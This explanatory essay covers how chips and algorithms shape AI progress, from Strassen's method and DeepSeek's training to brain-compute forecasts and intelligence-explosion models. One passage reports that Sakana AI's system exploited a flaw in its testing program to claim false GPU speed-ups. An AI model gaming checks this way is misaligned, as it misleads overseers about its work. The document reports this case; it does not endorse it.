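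The exponent leaves out any constant factor in the number of operations. Suppose the new method takes c × n^2.25 operations and the school method takes n³. The new method takes fewer operations only when n^0.75 is larger than c. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, a common size in a model with 70 billion weights, n^0.75 is about 860, so the new method would take more operations if c were 1,000. If c were a million, it would take fewer only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. One such matrix, at one byte per number, would fill the memory of about 35,000 Rubin GPUs.

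Even methods with a small overhead can be slower on a GPU. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but his method requires 18 block additions. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the standard method takes about 1.11 milliseconds for matrices with 8,192 rows. Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, or 0.14 milliseconds, on multiplications. But if the chip reads the blocks for each addition from memory and writes the result back, the additions take about 0.54 milliseconds. Good software can avoid some of this traffic by combining the additions with other steps, but the memory wall still takes away much of the advantage.

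Short number formats cause another problem, because the sum of two 8-bit numbers can need nine bits and may no longer fit the chip's 8-bit multipliers. Rounding the sum to fit adds errors, and each further level of blocks adds more.

No chipmaker or AI developer appears to have announced a product that uses the 9/4 method. Its value so far is theoretical. It also gives designers a limit, since no method can bring the exponent below 2.25.

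### Developers with restricted access to chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are a partial test of how far improved methods can replace hardware.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for China under the first US export rules. The H800 had the same rated speed for AI arithmetic as the H100, but its links to other GPUs had less than half the bandwidth. To work around this, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor groups on each GPU to manage communication and overlapped the exchange of data with the arithmetic, according to the company's technical report.

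V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the same year, uses all its parameters for every token and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. V3 matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests.

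| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million | 11 |

The two ratios are almost the same, so DeepSeek got about as much work from each GPU-hour as Meta did. Nearly all the saving came from needing fewer operations. DeepSeek valued the GPU time at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. In January 2025, the company followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model that it trained further with reinforcement learning.

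Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that month that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs, because it came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but his argument fits the usual estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year. Llama 3.1 was also easy to beat on efficiency, since it did not use a mixture of experts.

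Better methods make up for a shortage of chips only until competitors adopt them. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers with more GPUs could use them too. If the leading developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms), a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. That delay is shorter than a tenfold gap might suggest, but it does not disappear unless the smaller developer's methods stay better than everyone else's. The smaller developer may also catch up partly by training on the output of stronger models.

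DeepSeek's result shows how to manage with fewer or slightly weaker Nvidia chips, but doing without them is a harder test. In 2025, Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30% of their rated speed. Developers get a similar share from Nvidia's chips, so at least one Chinese team had made the software work. But the *Financial Times* reported the same year that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference.

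### Ideas that suit the hardware

Software has to suit the chips that exist, so chips also affect which ideas researchers pursue. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, the same model used in the early factoring work. At a tenth of the speed, each attempt would have taken about two months, making it very hard to try out changes. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait.

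Google had shown in the same year that large networks could learn from images without GPUs, but it used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days. In 2013, researchers at Stanford University trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. GPUs therefore made large networks, which were already possible without them, cheap enough for a university group.

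Transformers make better use of GPUs during training than LSTMs do. An LSTM reads one token at a time, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 steps in a row. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens at once. It compares every token with the earlier ones, which means about half a million comparisons in each layer for that text, but a GPU can do them in parallel. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives the sequential steps of older networks as a reason for replacing them.

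Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this effect the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out its main ingredients by the 1980s, but the computers of the time suited programs that followed logical rules. She warned that specialised chips would make the problem worse, because an idea that needs something other than large matrix multiplications now starts at a greater disadvantage. Spiking networks face this disadvantage today.

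Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the transformer's success was not purely luck. They compared it with the LSTM by number of operations rather than running time, so the transformer gained nothing from running faster on a GPU. It still needed far less compute, and its advantage grew with scale. Hooker could answer that transformers were better tuned after years of work, which researchers did because GPUs ran transformers well.

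Another reply is that researchers can redesign an idea to fit the chips. Albert Gu and Tri Dao did this in 2023 with Mamba, a language model that carries forward a summary of the text as an LSTM does. They chose a form of the calculation that a GPU can split into parallel parts, and wrote code that keeps the summary in fast on-chip memory. This weakens the claim that hardware shuts ideas out. But Gu and Dao needed expertise in both GPU programming and neural networks, and someone with a rival idea must be willing to do the same work before anyone knows whether the idea is any good.

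### AI systems that write chip code and help design chips

If AI reduces the effort that work takes, more ideas could get a fair test. AI can also speed up the hardware it runs on. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones.

AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster by finding a better way to divide the matrices into pieces. Total training time fell by only 1% because the routine accounted for about 5% of it, an example of Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to 700 extra chips for every 100,000.

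The same system also found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. This was a mathematical result, but the more useful speed-up came from arranging the ordinary method better.

OpenAI has reported a larger gain in inference. According to gentic.news, the company used GPT-5.5 to optimise its serving software, which made token generation 20% faster. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, hardware improvements take about five and a half months to produce the same gain.

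Much larger figures usually come from small tests. In one test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 made the training of a small model 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. This ratio depends heavily on how slow the original program was, and experts have already spent years improving the code for training frontier models. Automatic tests can also be wrong. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced GPU code that it said ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program.

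AI has a smaller role in designing the chips. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to decide where to place the large blocks of a circuit. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU since 2020, and that in its sixth-generation TPU the wiring in the blocks AlphaChip laid out was 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Shorter wires reduce energy use and signal delay, but a 6.2% reduction in part of a chip is small compared with the gains from a new process node.

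The size of this advantage is disputed. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of Google's method and found that commercial design software generally did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips and had used much less computing power. AlphaEvolve also contributed to a TPU by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Engineers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google planned to include the change in a later chip.

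Anthropic now makes Claude less effective at certain requests, including accelerator design, according to the Claude Fable 5 system card quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic's stated reason is that recent models can speed up their own development.

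## Would a breakthrough in chips bring a jump in machine intelligence?

The view that better chips will produce intelligent machines is older than today's AI industry. Its proponents usually estimate how much computing a brain does, work out when an affordable computer will do as much, and expect machine intelligence around then.

### Forecasts based on the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions each time it checked a point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the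 retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the computers running them cost about $1,000, since nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person.

His main evidence that hardware sets the pace of AI came from the field's history. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but tight budgets and a growing number of research groups kept the typical AI program at about one million instructions per second. After 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work well. Chess programs had improved all along, because computer companies lent their largest machines to run them. This contrast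 suggests that hardware mattered, but chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, and it rewards fast search more than most tasks do.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that whenever one computing technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, and gave nanotubes as one example. He was more definite in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Under the heading "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet", he recalled that he had called them the most likely technology for three-dimensional molecular computing in his 1999 book. Moravec also expected molecular computers to matter eventually, but thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without them.

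| Forecast | Computing done by a brain | When $1,000 would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | around 2023 in his model, around 2020 elsewhere in the essay |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second | around 2020 |

The 2005 trend line pointed to 2025, but Kurzweil gave an earlier date because he assumed that people would use specialised chips and idle computers on the internet.

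Moravec's forecast has held up fairly well for arithmetic. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card, in 2025 for $999. It can do about 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, twice Moravec's figure but only about a fortieth of Kurzweil's. An operation on a graphics card is less flexible than a general-purpose instruction, so this comparison favours the card. The forecast was much further off for memory. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at about 100,000 GB, and the card has 16 GB.

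Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec thought fast hardware was enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in 2001, and in 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to scan the brain and copy its design. Moravec came closer to current practice, expecting large computers, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's processing power, to train programs that many smaller machines would then run.

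In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used similar reasoning. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

### The brain and a Rubin GPU

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass between nerve cells, about 10^13 to 10^15 per second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 2001 figure falls near the top of this range because he assumed that every connection does 200 calculations per second, while the signal counts imply that most connections carry one signal per second or fewer.

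Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. These are the personal judgements of a philosopher by training, who warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and suspects that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is rated at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

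| Carlsmith's estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin GPUs with the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 10^13 | 1/400 |
| More likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1/4 |
| High end of the range | 10^17 | 25 |
| Less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 250,000 |

Kurzweil argued that such uncertainty hardly matters, because even a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by only about eight years. His argument assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 2.4-fold a year. At the recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 17 years, and going from the low end of Carlsmith's range to the high end takes 23.

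The comparison suggests that one GPU, or a few dozen, can do arithmetic fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain. It does not show that anyone has such a program, or that the program would fit in the GPUs' memory. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, it would fill about 350 Rubin GPUs. Hardware in Carlsmith's range was already available in 2020, when Nvidia's V100 GPU did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000.

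Training a model takes much more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A single Rubin GPU working at 40% of its 16-bit speed would take about 10,000 years to do the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

People seem to learn with far less computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would do about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure. Evolution may have done part of the brain's learning in advance, or current training methods may be inefficient. Either way, the year a chip matches the brain's speed is a poor guide to when developers can train a system that matches the brain's abilities.

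### If operations became ten times cheaper

Suppose a new chip cuts the full cost of each operation to a tenth, including servers and electricity. A developer with the same budget could then train with ten times the compute. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model gives a formula for the effect on loss (how badly a model predicts the next token). Recent work such as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still cites the study. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, the formula is:

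loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms come from having a limited model and limited data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. Starting from Chinchilla itself, this gives:

| | Chinchilla | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
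| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.0835 | 0.0564 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1632 | 0.1182 |
| Total loss | 1.9367 | 1.8646 |

The total falls by 3.7%, and the part that developers can reduce falls by 29%. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same data in 2024 and got different constants, which give a 2.7% fall in the total instead. The gain also shrinks with scale. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far larger than any in the data used to fit the formula, the original constants predict that the total falls by only 1.5%.

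A fall of a few per cent in loss can be important, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them are easy to predict. The formula predicts only this average, not which tokens improve. If the whole improvement in the table came from one token in a hundred, such as the result of a calculation, the probability of getting that token right would rise more than a thousandfold. If it were spread evenly, users might not notice it.

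Many useful tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a better model gets each step right 97% of the time instead of 95%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 4.8%, an eightfold gain. The same fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden new ability on a test of long tasks and be barely noticeable on a test of single steps.

Another way to judge the size of a tenfold gain is to ask how long developers normally take to achieve one.

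| Measure | Recent growth per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of the largest training runs | 15 times | 10 months |
| Training compute alone | 5 times | 17 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |

The breakthrough would therefore bring nearly six years of normal progress in chips at once, but only about ten months of progress in effective compute. The ten-month figure uses a 15-fold annual growth rate, which assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve between twofold and sixfold a year, the figure ranges from 12 months down to 8.

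### The case for a fast effect

Developers could benefit without a new idea. The Chinchilla formula describes how existing methods perform with more compute, so a developer could start a larger training run as soon as the chips were installed. People often call this a hardware overhang, meaning that existing algorithms could immediately use the available computing capacity. The term also covers hardware that is available before the software that can make good use of it, such as the gaming GPUs that were on sale for years before AlexNet showed in 2012 how well they could train neural networks.

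The benefit would come even sooner for existing models, because running them requires no new training. If operations cost a tenth as much, a company could serve ten times as many users on the same budget, or let a model work ten times as long on each problem.

Ordinary silicon products sometimes bring gains of this size for particular workloads. NVIDIA says its Rubin system can run the language model Kimi-K2-Thinking at a tenth of the cost per token of its predecessor, Blackwell. It also projects that training a very large mixture-of-experts model in a month would take a quarter as many GPUs. Both figures are NVIDIA's own, for workloads it chose, but they show that customers can move existing kinds of model to a new chip without inventing new algorithms.

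The effect would come fastest from a chip that did the same matrix multiplications in the same number formats, worked with existing software, and was made in existing factories. Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months under roughly those conditions.

### The case for a slow effect

A new kind of transistor meets few of those conditions. Engineers need models of how it behaves and software for designing circuits with it. Manufacturers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, and then build or convert factories. Programmers must adapt their code. The chip also needs enough memory, which is already in short supply.

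Nanotubes show how long this can take. Groups at Delft University of Technology and IBM made the first nanotube transistors in 1998, the year Moravec's forecast appeared. The first nanotube computer came 15 years later, and SkyWater's prototype came 12 years after that. Now, 28 years after the first transistors, there is still no sign of a nanotube processor on sale.

Progress had often looked faster than this. Kurzweil reported that in 2003 the company Nantero had made a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions, all pointing the right way. Kurzweil (2007) said a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year. But a junction that stores a bit is much simpler than a processor, in which thousands of transistors have to work together.

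Nanotubes may be an unusually slow case. Silicon kept improving, so manufacturers had little reason to spend billions on replacing it. Moravec pointed out that when silicon chips ran into serious problems in the 1970s, companies quickly paid to develop many solutions that had been waiting in laboratories for years. AI developers now spend far more on chips than anyone did when nanotube research began, which could shorten the delay for a technology that clearly worked.

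A long delay also reduces the gain. If silicon's performance per dollar keeps rising by 30% to 49% a year, it will be 14 to 54 times as high in ten years. A chip that costs a tenth as much per operation as today's silicon, but takes ten years to reach factories, would then be worse value than the silicon chips available at that time.

Even a successful launch would add capacity gradually. Suppose the new chip delivered ten times as much computing power per dollar as its rivals, but factories could make only enough to account for 5% of the industry's chip spending in the first year. The other 95% would go to ordinary chips, so the industry would get 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as much new computing power as it would without the new chip. A single developer could gain much more if it could outbid everyone else for the entire supply.

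Data would be another limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would need about 41 trillion tokens of training data, and one trained with ten times as much compute would need 129 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. Another tenfold increase in compute would require more text than that, so developers would have to repeat text, generate their own, or use the compute in other ways.

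### AI that improves its own chips

AI might shorten some of these delays by doing the research itself. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and manufacturing methods, or control robots that build more chips. Each loop would produce more or better AI, which could then do more of the same work.

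A feedback loop does not always speed up, because new ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues use a number called r, which is how many times the output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of output takes 12 months. In a simple model, the next doublings take:

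| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 4 | 7.1 months | 4.2 months |

For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, they start from a historical figure of about 5, which covers everything the industry put into research. They reduce it to 3 because human thinking made up perhaps 60% of that effort, double it to 6 because more computing power also allows more capable models, and then lower it to about 4 because the easier improvements have already been made. For chip production, r should be at least about 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and higher if the robots also improve their own design.

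| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Delays in actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | months for a large training run |
| Chip technology | about 65% | 15 months for the first TPU, about ten years for IBM's nanosheet transistor |
| Chip production | about 80% | three to five years to build a factory |

These probabilities are the researchers' own rough judgements and leave out regulation and other human limits. They rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops are combined, and to about 90% for all three loops. But the loops that seem most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays.

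A later model suggests that the feedback could be powerful even if AI does little of the hardware work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second kind of feedback, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other areas leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which a quantity in the equations becomes infinite.

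### Objections to the feedback argument

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that many such models wrongly treat feedback as continuous. Each improvement takes time to feed into the next, a delay Ord calls the generation time. An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this delay matters. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and every doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the others take one year, six months, three months and so on. The doublings take four years in total, after which speed would be infinite.

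If factories need at least six months to make and test each generation of chips, there are only four doublings in the first four years, and computers become 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. After that, their speed quadruples every year. Ord proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, so this limit rules out a singularity but not very rapid progress.

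Ord also notes that developing faster chips has taken more and more researchers and money, and that physics sets a final limit. Davidson and colleagues agree that acceleration must end eventually. They expect r to fall below 1 as chips approach such limits, but think a great deal of progress is possible first.

Researchers working at the same time may also duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual model infers the strength of the feedback from past growth in research effort and results. That growth came from human teams that expanded over many years, and suddenly adding a vast number of AI researchers might be less productive. If doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41%, a hundredfold increase raises it tenfold. Extra researchers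 also cannot make a wafer go through a factory faster.

The values of r are also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration as future work, along with adding separate research sectors for hardware and data to its model.

A cheaper chip could have its largest early effect on the software loop, because the same budget would pay for ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. If AI did all the research and the 41% figure held, software progress would at first be about 3.2 times as fast, so methods that now improve threefold a year would improve about 32-fold a year. If people still did the half of the work that AI could not speed up, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast, and methods would improve about fivefold a year.
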